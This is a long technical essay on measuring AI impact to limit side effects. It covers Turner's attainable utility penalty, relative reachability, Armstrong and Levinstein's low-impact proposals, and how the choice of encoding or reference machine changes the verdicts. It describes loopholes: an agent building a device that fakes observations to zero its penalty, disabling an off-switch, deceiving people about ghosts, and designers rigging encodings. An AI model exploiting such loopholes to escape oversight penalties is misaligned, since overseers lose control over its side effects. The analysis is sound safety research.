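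A designer could easily push the share much higher by building a rigged machine that gives a one-bit description to the goal that scores 1 if the agent has just done nothing and 0 otherwise. The impact unit is then at least 1/2, while no penalty can exceed 1 because the weights add up to at most 1. With N = 10, S can't exceed 0.2 for any action, including disabling an off-switch. Turner suggested guarding against an unusually large unit by taking the smallest non-zero value among 50 similar actions, but that wouldn't help here because all 50 differ from doing nothing. The goal also has a short description in ordinary languages, so the interpreter for the rigged machine needn't look suspicious.

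A verdict can be wrong even if it is the same in every language. The utility functions depend on what the agent observes, so an agent might build a device that shows it whatever observations would keep each attainable utility unchanged. It could then pursue its main goal freely with a penalty of zero on every reference machine. Turner knew of this trick and proposed a penalty of 1.01, just over the limit, for any action that doesn't make the main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. He hoped this would rule out the steps needed to build the device.

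### Experiments with random goals

No computer can add up all computable utility functions, so the experiments used a few random goals with equal weights. They therefore don't test weighting by description length, though they do test whether an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together.

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tested an impact penalty in five small grid worlds, each with one possible side effect. The side effects were pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. By default, the penalty used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. None of these goals described the side effects.

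A planning agent with this penalty got the best outcome in all five worlds. Relative reachability succeeded in three, and an ordinary learner with no penalty in two. A penalised agent that learned by trial and error, without a model of the world, failed only the off-switch test, because it compared acting with waiting over just one step. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if, like their penalty, it compared each action with doing nothing at that step and penalised gains as well as losses.

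Five random goals were enough to discourage side effects. If attainable utilities were unrelated, the researchers would have needed an enormous number before one happened to do so. This is good evidence that attainable utilities are correlated in these worlds, where wedging a crate into a corner makes many states permanently unreachable. It is weaker evidence about a far more detailed world, where a random function of everything the agent can see might depend mostly on the positions of air molecules.

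The 2019 paper replaced the paperclip unit with the total utility the agent could attain on all the auxiliary goals by doing nothing. The averaging argument still works, with the proportional change in each goal's attainable utility taking the place of r_u. For example, reaching the target square ends the episode, which reduces every attainable utility to zero. Each one therefore changes by 100%, so whatever the goals are, the scaled penalty equals λ, the number that sets the penalty's strength. The paper reports that when λ was above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching the target, even though the goals were random and the worlds differed.

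The paper also proves that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same factor makes no difference to the agent, provided the unit is a penalty calculated from those rewards. But multiplying only one of them in effect changes its weight. A goal scored from 0 to 1,000 counts as much as a goal scored from 0 to 1 whose description is about ten bits shorter. Anyone who chooses auxiliary goals by hand therefore also chooses weights, even without mentioning description length.

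### From grid worlds to SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to much larger games in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed fragile green patterns, which did not affect its reward.

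The researchers used a single auxiliary goal. They collected 100,000 frames of what the agent saw while exploring at random, then trained an encoder to compress each frame into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. In three of the four tasks, the penalty cut side effects to 27.8%, 63% and 39% of what the same learning algorithm produced without it. In the fourth, it cut them to about 75%. The 39% came from the task with randomly appearing cells, where the penalised agent also earned 11% more reward. The researchers tested the agents in the environments they had trained in.

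With a single goal there are no relative weights to choose, but the encoding still mattered. The researchers also tried using a random projection of the picture (a random weighted sum of its pixels) as the auxiliary reward, with no trained encoder. This cut side effects by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells, made no difference in the red-cell task, and did worse than the encoder in the other two. The learned encoding may have given the agent a reward that was easier to predict, or it may have changed which goals the penalty protected. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

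In the grid worlds, more goals had meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight goals did worse than one. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying a pattern reduces attainable utility for most goals, so one goal is usually enough to detect the damage. This would explain why extra goals didn't help, but not why eight did worse than one. Their data also suggest that rewards drawn from more detailed encodings were harder to learn, so the agent may have had poor estimates of its attainable utilities.

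Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), collects both sets of experiments. Later researchers have kept the basic form of the penalty and changed what goes into it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) averages only the losses across several value functions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent will accept shutdown and correction, using auxiliary utilities to encourage reversible actions. The proof doesn't assume any specific choice of utilities. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace attainable utilities with any scores overseers can supply, such as a smaller model's assessment, and drop the scaling unit because their method adjusts the penalty's strength automatically. An overseer that scores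 actions out of 100 will then count for more than one that scores them out of 1, unless the scores are put on a common scale.

### Whose abilities, in whose terms?

Turner's formula measures what the agent can achieve as a proxy for what people can achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how an AI might learn to protect someone in its care, points out that this method protects "the agent's own options". An action that ruins people's prospects but leaves the agent's untouched would incur little penalty in any description language.

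One could try to measure people's attainable utilities directly. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) argued that events feel important to people because they change how well people can get what they want. He thought almost any encoding would work for this purpose if it could represent what the person cares about, though one that treated everything as a single state would not.

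John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that people's goals concern variables in their own models of the world, which need not correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy. An AI that protects these people's ability to get what they expect to value can do so by deceiving them about ghosts. Since ghosts don't exist, it is unclear what it would mean for the AI to protect people's ability to make actual ghosts happy.

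Turner accepted the point and added that an AI might distract someone who is about to drive off a cliff, because realising the danger would lower the person's own estimate of what they can achieve. He conceded that the theory wasn't precise enough to serve as an explicit objective. His practical method was meant to avoid the difficulty by penalising the AI for disempowering behaviour instead of measuring human goals. Wentworth's objection is about more than the weights, because an interpreter can translate any program from one language to another but can't supply a real object for the program to refer to.

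Turner later became more interested in penalising an agent only for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. He gave a 65% chance that, for superhuman systems, this would work better than penalising gains in its ability to achieve other goals. With only one goal, the weight appears in both the penalty and the impact unit and cancels, so the verdict would depend only on how the action and the unit affect that goal, not on the reference machine.

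Even so, he wasn't very enthusiastic about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. In 2024 he wrote that the work had not yet mattered for advanced AI, since systems that learn from language seemed unlikely to take an instruction so literally that they broke vases. He thought the method might one day help language-model agents recognise when to check with a person before doing something drastic, though asking them to might be enough.

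## Impact measured as change in a list of world variables

Turner's penalty measures what an agent can achieve. An older approach is to list facts about the world and penalise the AI for changing them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) developed this approach in detail in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, hoping that even a badly chosen goal, such as making paperclips, would be safe if the AI changed very little while pursuing it. The facts have to be written in some encoding, and changing the encoding can affect the number of changed facts far more than it affects description lengths.

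### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the objective

U = u − μR,

where u is the score for its task, R is the impact penalty and μ sets the penalty's strength. They put an upper limit on u so that no gain on the task can justify an enormous impact.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" defines the penalty R by comparison with a world where the AI is not switched on. In its thought experiment, the signal that switches on the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. R measures how much the future the AI expects given X differs from the future it expects given ¬X.

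Comparing complete worlds would be useless, because a world that contains the running AI has probability zero given ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore sort worlds into cells using billions of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if they agree on every variable after rounding. The penalty is the largest change in any cell's probability:

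R = max over cells C of |P(C | X) − P(C | ¬X)|.

The variables only have to be numerous and varied enough that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. They don't have to capture what people care about. The list must exclude variables that would reveal X directly, such as the AI's own electricity use, though it could include the whole county's.

Taken literally, this formula can become weaker as the list grows. Suppose there are 1,000 variables and, without the AI, each is an independent fair coin toss. Every cell then has probability 2^(−1000). If the AI seizes control of 500 variables and fixes their values, the cells that remain possible have probability 2^(−500) each, so R is about 3 × 10^(−151). The penalty is almost zero even though the AI has fixed half the variables on the list. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes over all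 cells, is almost 1 here, its maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other formulas of this kind.

The penalty's strength, μ, is also hard to set. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if designers weaken the penalty gradually, as Turner later advised for his own penalty, the AI might do nothing through a million reductions, and the next reduction might skip the safe range.

### Important variables and maxed-out penalties

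In *Low impact*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that which variables matter depends on human values, so a list of them would take many bits to specify. Low impact was attractive because it might have a much simpler definition than "avoid bad effects", and a list chosen to reflect human values loses that advantage.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes a problem Armstrong had raised with using a list of large physical objects, which may look like a neutral alternative. An AI might calculate that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

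Arbital also describes how a penalty can stop working when the AI learns more. Suppose R is the number of variables an action affects. In a crude model of the world, most actions affect few variables. In a more accurate model, moving a thumb causes a slight change in the gravitational pull on every atom its gravity can reach, so every action affects every variable. If all actions have the same maximum impact M, the objective becomes u − μM, so the AI ranks actions by u alone. The penalty could keep the AI cautious throughout training and then stop restraining it once its model of physics improved.

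Measuring how far atoms move, instead of counting them, makes the penalty depend on the AI's model in a different way. If the AI decided that the world contains only quarks, a penalty defined on atoms would fall to zero. Arbital therefore considers a distance that would behave sensibly in any model the AI might adopt, from chess moves to quantum fields, and notes that even stating this requirement is difficult. Naiff and Goel found very little research on how an impact measure should respond to changes in the AI's model.

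Using the AI's predictions avoids part of the problem. In the discussion of Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared a hurricane to the parity of a million events, where changing any one event changes the outcome. If the AI regards one of the other events as a fair coin toss, the hurricane's probability stays at 50% whatever the AI does. A penalty based on probabilities then ignores the AI's chaotic influence on the weather, but it still counts effects the AI can foresee, including welcome ones. Another commenter imagined an AI whose correct answer to a mathematical question would predictably lead to a new energy technology. Answering would have a large impact, and so might refusing, because a refusal would reveal that the answer was important.

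### Two bits, described two ways

Suppose x is 1 when a lamp is on and y is 1 when a door is open. Another encoding keeps x but replaces y with z = x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. Nothing is lost, because y = x XOR z. Yet the number of variables that an event changes depends on the encoding:

| Event | Variables changed in (x, y) | Variables changed in (x, z) |
|---|---|---|
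| Only the lamp switches | 1 | 2 |
| Only the door moves | 1 | 1 |
| Both change | 2 | 1 |

A rule that allows at most one variable to change forbids changing both things in the first encoding and switching the lamp alone in the second. Someone who started with x and z would define y by the same formula, so z isn't artificial just because its definition uses x and y.

The effect grows with the number of variables. Given n bits, we can keep one, x, and replace each of the others with its XOR with x. An event that changed only x in the original list changes all n variables in the new one, and an event that changed every original variable changes only x. With a billion variables, the count can go from one to a billion or from a billion to one, although a short loop can translate between the lists. By the invariance theorem, such a short program could change a description length by only about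 its own length.

Anyone who knows which variables a disaster will change can build an encoding in which the disaster changes only one. As with rigged machines, an auditor could spot a long, irregular pattern of changes written into the encoding. But if the disaster changes every variable, the encoding needs only the loop above, which contains no such pattern.

Armstrong and Levinstein's cells avoid this problem. Worlds that agree on x and y also agree on x and z, so both encodings produce the same cells and the same R. Their measure still depends on the encoding in two ways: which variables the list leaves out and how coarsely it rounds the values.

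Naiff and Goel's mathematical version of the measure lacks this protection. It turns each world into a list of numbers and takes the expected largest difference in any one number. A 1% rise in air pressure is a change of about 1,013 in pascals but 0.01 in atmospheres, so changing the unit could decide whether air pressure outweighs everything else on the list or hardly counts.

### Miller's weather

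In 1974 the philosopher David Miller used the same kind of recoding against attempts to measure how close a false theory is to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his example with three kinds of weather: hot, rainy and windy. Miller defined "minnesotan" as hot if and only if rainy, and "arizonan" as hot if and only if windy. If the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, three false theories compare as follows:

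| Theory | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Errors about hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

The theory closest to the truth in one language is the furthest from it in the other. The table also applies to impact. Suppose the weather would be hot, rainy and windy without the AI, and the three rows are the outcomes the AI could bring about instead. Each error count is then the number of variables the AI would change. An AI that minimises impact would make the weather cold, rainy and windy when impact is counted in one language, and cold, dry and still when it is counted in the other.

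One reply is that heat, rain and wind are natural properties and Miller's inventions aren't. On this view, developed science is our best guide to which properties are natural. The encyclopedia's objection is that until we know which they are, we can't even estimate closeness to the truth. Learning that it is rainy would favour the first theory over the second only if "rainy" is a natural property. Impact measures face a further difficulty, since the properties of fundamental physics may well be natural, but penalizing changes to them leads back to the maxed-out atoms.

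Pavel Tichý, whose theory was one of Miller's targets, replied that the two languages aren't translations of each other. He argued that they divide up the possibilities differently, and that each possibility is partly defined by which others are its neighbours. This removes the contradiction, but leaves people who think in different terms unable to agree on who is closer to the truth. An AI's designers would still have to choose one set of possibilities before computing a penalty.

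### Measures that ignore the encoding

We can compare two probability distributions without referring to variables. Total variation adds up differences in probability over all possible worlds, and renaming the worlds only rearranges the terms of the sum. Renaming also leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence unchanged, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from one distribution using a code designed for the other. Neither measure depends on whether we describe worlds by (x, y) or (x, z).

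For complete descriptions of the world, total variation is 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite whatever the AI does. These are their maximum values, reached because the AI is running in every world given X and in none given ¬X, so the two distributions don't overlap. Armstrong and Levinstein reject the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it is infinite, and suggest looking for a bounded alternative. But a bound alone isn't enough, since total variation is bounded and still can't distinguish one action by the AI from another.

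Grouping worlds into cells can lower total variation but never raise it. So to get a useful number, someone must decide which differences to ignore, which means choosing variables again.

An invariant measure can't settle this decision. Suppose that, without the AI, an atom has a 50% chance of ending up to the left of a line, and a dam has an independent 50% chance of holding. One action guarantees that the atom ends up on the left, and another guarantees that the dam bursts. Each action changes the distribution of outcomes by a total variation distance of 0.5. Any other invariant formula must also give the atom and the dam equal weight, because swapping their labels turns one case into the other.

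Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of undetectability seems to avoid the choice of variables. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had little impact. An AI might similarly aim for a future in which an observer, perhaps fifty years later, couldn't tell whether anyone had switched it on. An ideal observer with all the evidence might always be able to tell, which would max out the penalty again. They therefore propose giving the observer a growing random sample of the evidence and recording what fraction it needs before one hypothesis predicts the sample ten times as well as the other. (The fraction is larger for an AI that is harder to detect, so the penalty would have to fall as the fraction rises.)

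Sampling brings back the dependence on encoding. Suppose the AI leaves a trace in one record out of a million and the observer knows what the others would contain. A small sample will probably miss that record. If the archive instead stores each of the other records as its XOR with the altered one, any single record reveals the AI's trace. A more basic objection is that an AI could do terrible things to people and incur no penalty if the traces had disappeared by the time the observer looked.

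### Taking the worst case over several encodings

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest comparing the general shape of the two distributions, using features such as their means, variances and peaks. These features depend on how one measures distance between worlds, so ideally the two distributions should have similar features under a wide variety of natural metrics. An AI would then have to look harmless in many encodings at once. They also propose a similar test across goals, which takes a large set of utility functions, meant to cover more or less everything people may care about, and penalises the largest difference that knowing X makes to the expected value of any of them. Attainable utility preservation averages over goals instead of taking the largest difference.

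The lamp and the door show both the strength and the limits of this hedge. Here is the number of changed variables in three encodings:

| Event | (x, y) | (x, z) | (y, z) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lamp switches | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the door moves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both change | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the first two encodings and a limit of one variable, the hedge allows the AI to move the door and forbids the other two events. Adding the third encoding makes the hedge forbid all three events, and a limit of two would allow them all.

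The same thing happens with longer lists. Suppose an event changes k of n variables, including x. If we replace every other variable with its XOR with x, the event changes n − k + 1 variables. Either k or n − k + 1 is more than half of n. So if the hedge includes the original encoding and one such recoding for each variable, every event counts as changing more than half of the variables. Admitting only encodings with short translations doesn't prevent this, because each of these recodings needs only one loop and the name of one variable, and that name takes 30 bits if there are a billion variables.

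The hedge is therefore useful only with a limited list of encodings that mostly agree about ordinary actions. It does make steering harder for a developer. Adding an encoding can raise the worst case but never lower it, so adding a rigged one doesn't help. To get a harmful action approved, the developer would have to remove an encoding that exposes the harm or raise the limit, and an auditor can check for both.

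Choosing the list by asking for "natural" encodings raises Miller's problem again. Armstrong and Levinstein encounter it when they consider an AI that learns a concept of low impact from cases where ¬X holds. The concept "if ¬X, nothing happens; if X, a nuclear war starts" fits all those cases. They see no easy way to exclude such concepts, and compare them to Nelson Goodman's "grue", a colour word that means green before some date and blue after it.

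Naiff and Goel suggest taking the worst case over people instead, so that an act counts as high-impact if anyone would call it that. They argue that people agree more about impact than about value, since Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event. This seems right for events like invasions, but for everyday actions, one person who objects to nearly everything would be enough to stop the AI from acting.

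### Counting reachable states

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, don't count changed variables. Their penalty measures how many states of the world the agent has made harder to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; v) − R(s; v), 0).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the last step, and the sum runs over all states v in the set S. R(s; v) is the reachability of v from s, which in the simplest version is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from s to v.

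Their example has two vases, each intact or broken, which gives four possible states. If both start intact and the agent breaks one, two of the four states become unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. If vase 2 breaks in the baseline and the agent breaks vase 1, only one state reachable from the baseline is lost, so the penalty is 1/4. Simpler penalties based on whether the agent can return to the baseline give the maximum for any irreversible change, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred.

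Renaming the states doesn't affect this penalty, so the XOR recoding makes no difference, but splitting states does affect it. Suppose the encoding also records which of ten positions a flower occupies in vase 1, and the agent can move the flower freely while that vase is intact. There are now 20 states with vase 1 intact and two with it broken. Starting with both vases intact, breaking vase 1 loses 20 of the 22 states, a penalty of 0.91, while breaking vase 2 loses 11, so its penalty is still 0.5. The two penalties were equal before the encoding included the flower. If the encoding left out the vases, there would be no penalty for breaking them.

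Too much detail makes the penalty useless. If states record the position of every molecule, then after any action other than waiting, the agent may be unable to reach any state it could have reached had it waited. The penalty is then the same for all these actions, because it equals the total reachability that waiting would have preserved, divided by |S|.

Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant for large worlds that gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target, with a state at distance δ earning e^(−δ). This requires a measure of distance between states, and a measure that counts differing variables depends on the encoding, as in Miller's example. They also suggest learning from people which states deserve more weight. They criticise rival methods for relying on features of the state, but for realistic worlds their own method needs a choice of states, distances or weights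 that serves much the same purpose. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argues more generally that a "side effect" presupposes both a goal and an ontology that divides the world into separate effects.

One could use the coarsest set of states that still distinguishes everything people care about. This would exclude irrelevant molecules, but finding the set requires knowing what people care about. The exact method also compares all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond grid worlds.

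### Side effects of language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) concludes that impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because the measures need observable states and these agents work in open-ended environments. Researchers studying side effects in language-model agents have mostly replaced a general measure of impact with a description of the particular software.

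*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but there are two with the same subject, so the agent should ask which one. For every task, the designers list the items and fields the agent may change, with a small allowance for bookkeeping. Any other successful change counts as collateral damage, which occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models have since overtaken both.

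These results don't depend on how many variables an unauthorised action changes, because one is enough, but they depend on where the designers set the boundary. The paper calls its boundary an auditable default and not a "universally correct boundary". The encoding is also less arbitrary than in Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, because office software already divides the world into messages, events and tickets, and its makers didn't choose that division to make any particular AI look safe.

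Other work also takes its categories from designers. *POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible an agent's actions are, using a typed ontology of the things those actions affect, so that people can inspect the expected side effects before the agent acts. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes research arguing that a tool's interface should state its effects. The interface can even determine whether two identical requests count as one effect or two. In one study the paper cites, agents often repeated a request while the first attempt was still in progress. Attaching a key that lets the system recognise duplicates reduced repeated writes from 28% to 4%.

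An explicit penalty can also help when designers know which harm to look for. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in test cases designed to tempt the agents. It also made the agents less helpful, with the share of favours they granted falling from 77.5% to 70.5%.

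Software records cover only part of what an agent does. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether an unauthorised message left the workspace, but doesn't measure the harm the message caused afterwards.

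## Separating structure from noise with structure functions and sophistication

When a robot spills a bucket of sand, a full description of the result has to give the position of every grain, which may take millions of bits. "A bucket of sand spread over this floor" is far shorter and covers nearly everything about the spill that a safety criterion should count. So a criterion might limit only the part of a description that states a pattern, and ignore random detail. It could treat concepts the same way, counting the bits that state the rule defining a concept but not the bits that describe accidental features of its examples. Chaotic side effects, which can push other impact measures to their maximum, would then count for almost nothing.

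None of the safety proposals described above works this way, so the criterion is hypothetical. The measures of structure it would need come from research on statistics, physics and the choice of training data. They are attractive because Kolmogorov's method finds the pattern by counting bits, whereas a list of world variables requires someone to decide which details matter. But counting bits still requires a description language, and the method adds further choices.

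### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov proposed the method in the mid-1970s, and Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, explains the modern version. A model of a string x is any finite set S that contains x. It costs K(S) bits, the length of the shortest program that lists all the members of S and then stops. With the index that picks out x, the two-part code has K(S) + log2|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The structure function gives the best available trade-off between the parts:

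h_x(α) = min { log2|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }.

This is the amount of noise that remains after spending at most α bits on structure. No model can bring the total much below K(x), because a two-part code is itself a description of x. If the total comes close to K(x), the model is sufficient. The cheapest sufficient model is the minimal sufficient statistic, and its cost is the sophistication of x. The definition uses a slack of c bits to say what counts as close:

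soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : S contains x and K(S) + log2|S| ≤ K(x) + c }.

For example, let x be a typical string of the kind used earlier to illustrate two-part codes, with 1,000 bits and exactly 100 ones. Here are four of its models:

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| All strings of 1,000 bits with 100 ones | 20 | 464 | 484 |
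| The part containing x, if we divide that set into 2^200 equal parts | 220 | 264 | 484 |
| x alone | 484 | 0 | 484 |

The 20 bits in the second row encode the numbers 1,000 and 100. The figures leave out a short fixed routine for listing each set, whose length depends on the language. Grünwald and Vitányi show that very few of the strings with 100 ones have a description much shorter than 464 bits, so 484 bits is close to the minimum for a typical one. The last three models are therefore all sufficient. The set of strings with 100 ones has the shortest description of the three, so the sophistication of x is about 20 bits.

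This string would pass a rule that allowed at most 100 bits of structure but fail one that allowed at most 100 bits of description. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses would pass the structure rule by a wider margin, because its sophistication is about 10 bits.

### Changing the machine

Changing the machine affects K(S) but not the length of the index. A set that costs α bits on V costs at most α + c_UV on U. Writing the machine above the h, we get

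h^U_x(α + c_UV) ≤ h^V_x(α).

The same holds with the machines exchanged, so switching machines moves the curve sideways by at most a translation constant. The invariance theorem gives an equally strong guarantee for description length.

Sophistication is the leftmost point on the curve where the total is within c bits of K(x), and a change of language can move it much further than it moves the curve. Suppose the language changes only by adding ten bits to every program that lists two or more strings. The set of strings with 100 ones now takes 30 bits to describe, for a total of 494. With a slack of 5 bits the limit is 489, so neither this set nor any other with more than one member qualifies. The set containing only x still does, at 484 bits. The ten-bit change has therefore raised the sophistication of x from 20 bits to 484 without changing K(x), and x now fails the rule that allowed 100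 bits of structure.

*Two problems for sophistication* (Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, 2015) proves a general version of this. When the models are finite sets, some universal language makes the sophistication of every string equal to its full description length, to within a constant, so all the noise counts as structure.

A larger slack would protect against this. Suppose S is the cheapest sufficient model on V with slack c. On U it costs at most c_UV bits more, while K(x) may be up to c_VU bits lower, so S still qualifies if the slack grows by the sum of the two constants:

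soph^U_(c + c_UV + c_VU)(x) ≤ soph^V_c(x) + c_UV.

That sum is 747 bits for the lambda calculus and combinatory logic. But in the example, a slack of 526 bits already admits the set of all 1,000-bit strings, and the pattern of 100 ones disappears from the measurement. Allowing enough slack to cover the difference between these two tiny languages would therefore erase the structure the slack was meant to protect.

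Extra slack matters less for longer objects. For a million-bit string with 100,000 ones, the corresponding gap is about 531,000 bits, so an extra 747 bits of slack can't hide the pattern. A pattern survives a change of language if it shortens the description by much more than the translation constants. Bloem and his co-authors note that the literature offers no obvious way to choose the slack for a given language.

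### Changing the kind of model

A probability distribution P can also serve as a model of x in place of a finite set, with log2(1/P(x)) bits for the noise. Vereshchagin and Shen's survey *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) explains why this makes little difference. If k is the smallest whole number for which P(x) is at least 2^(−k), then x belongs to the set of all strings with probability at least 2^(−k). Since probabilities add up to 1, this set has at most 2^k members, so picking out x takes at most k bits. Describing the set requires only P and k, and for a 1,000-bit string, k normally takes about ten bits.

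A model can also be a total function, a program that gives an output for every input. The program is then the structure and its input is the noise. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) collects results showing that sets, distributions and total functions give nearly the same curve. The values and the slack may each shift by an amount proportional to the logarithm of the string's length. Bédard describes three criteria for a good model: the shortest two-part code, the smallest set, and the set in which x is most typical. Up to logarithmic terms, the resulting curves all contain the same information.

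This agreement holds for a single string. *Algorithmic statistics* warns that when one model has to explain several independent outcomes of the same experiment, a set can't always replace a distribution. This problem would arise for an AI that repeats an action many times.

*Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, 2001) reports that if models can also be partial functions, which may run forever on some inputs, the minimal sufficient statistic has a complexity of about zero for every string. This is because an interpreter for the reference machine is itself a partial function. The interpreter takes a fixed number of bits to describe, and it prints x when given the shortest program for x as input. Together, the interpreter and program are as short as possible, but this description treats the whole content of x as noise.

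The same thing happens with a set if its program doesn't have to stop after listing every member. In the example, a program can run every program of up to 484 bits and print the outputs as they appear. The set of those outputs contains x, has fewer than 2^485 members, and takes only about nine bits to specify, apart from the fixed routine. But at any given time some of the programs may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. The definition excludes such sets by requiring the program to list every member and stop. The choice of model class therefore determines whether there is any structure to limit.

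### Changing the slack

Even with the machine and the class of models fixed, a string's sophistication can depend heavily on the slack. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for any large enough slack c, there are infinitely many strings whose sophistication falls by at least three quarters of their length when the slack rises by a fixed multiple of log c. This increase doesn't depend on the length of the string. For a million-bit string of this kind, it removes at least 750,000 bits of apparent structure. They conclude that a string's sophistication is better thought of as a function of c than as one number.

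Jumps like this are possible because the curve can take almost any shape. For example, suppose a 20-bit model gives a two-part code 60 bits longer than K(x), no model shorter than 700,000 bits reduces that excess, and a 700,000-bit model reduces it to 50 bits. The sophistication is then 700,000 bits with a slack of 55 bits, but only 20 bits with a slack of 60.

Coarse sophistication was designed to repair this by making slack cost something:

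csoph(x) = min over c of { c + soph_c(x) }.

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, describe coarse sophistication as a simple fix for brittleness. In the case just given, the minimum is 20 + 60 = 80 bits, with no need to choose a slack. Coarse sophistication also helps with changes of language. When multi-member sets took ten more bits to describe, the sophistication of the string with 100 ones jumped by 464 bits, but its coarse sophistication rises only from 20 to 40 bits, because the model now takes 30 bits to describe and needs 10 bits of slack.

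A general guarantee follows from the inequality in the last section but one:

csoph^U(x) ≤ csoph^V(x) + 2c_UV + c_VU.

For the lambda calculus and combinatory logic, the added terms are 877 bits in one direction and 1,364 in the other. Coarse sophistication thus has the usual kind of invariance theorem, with somewhat larger constants than description length has. It removes the extra fragility caused by splitting the description in two, but its result still depends on the language at least as much as a plain bit count does.

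### Almost everything has low sophistication

A more serious problem for a safety criterion is that, in every language, sophistication is tiny for nearly every object we could encounter. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans show why. Let k be the length of the shortest program for x, and consider the set of all outputs of k-bit programs that finish within A(k) steps. A is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no physical computer could run for A(k) steps unless k is very small. Because of the time limit, a program can list the whole set and stop, so the set is a legitimate model. It has at most 2^k members, and describing it takes only k and a fixed routine.

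If the shortest program for x finishes within that limit, x belongs to the set and has coarse sophistication of at most 2K(k) plus a constant. Even if the shortest description of x is a million bits long, writing k in self-delimiting form takes only a few dozen bits. With total functions as models, those bits aren't needed, and the coarse sophistication stays below a fixed constant. Even the complete works of Shakespeare, if built into a process that generates data, would count as noise under this measure.

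Aaronson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about physical systems. Suppose a short program with random inputs simulates two liquids mixing. The set of all outcomes about as probable as the actual one is a good model of that outcome, and it takes few bits to describe because the program and the probability determine it. The outcome therefore has low sophistication with overwhelming probability, however intricate it looks.

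An n-bit string is α-stochastic if some model that can be described in at most α bits makes the string look typical, to within α bits. *Algorithmic statistics* shows that any given randomised program prints an n-bit string that isn't α-stochastic with probability at most 2^(−α) times some power of n. At α = 100, 2^(−α) is about one in 10^30.

So spilled sand, a working factory and an engineered virus would probably all pass a limit of a few hundred bits on sophistication. Bits that people would regard as the virus's design would count as an index into a huge set of computable objects. Even the sand might fail a much lower limit, because the fixed routines alone could use up the allowed bits. Choosing a more natural reference machine wouldn't help, since the bound holds on all of them.

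### Structure made of halting information

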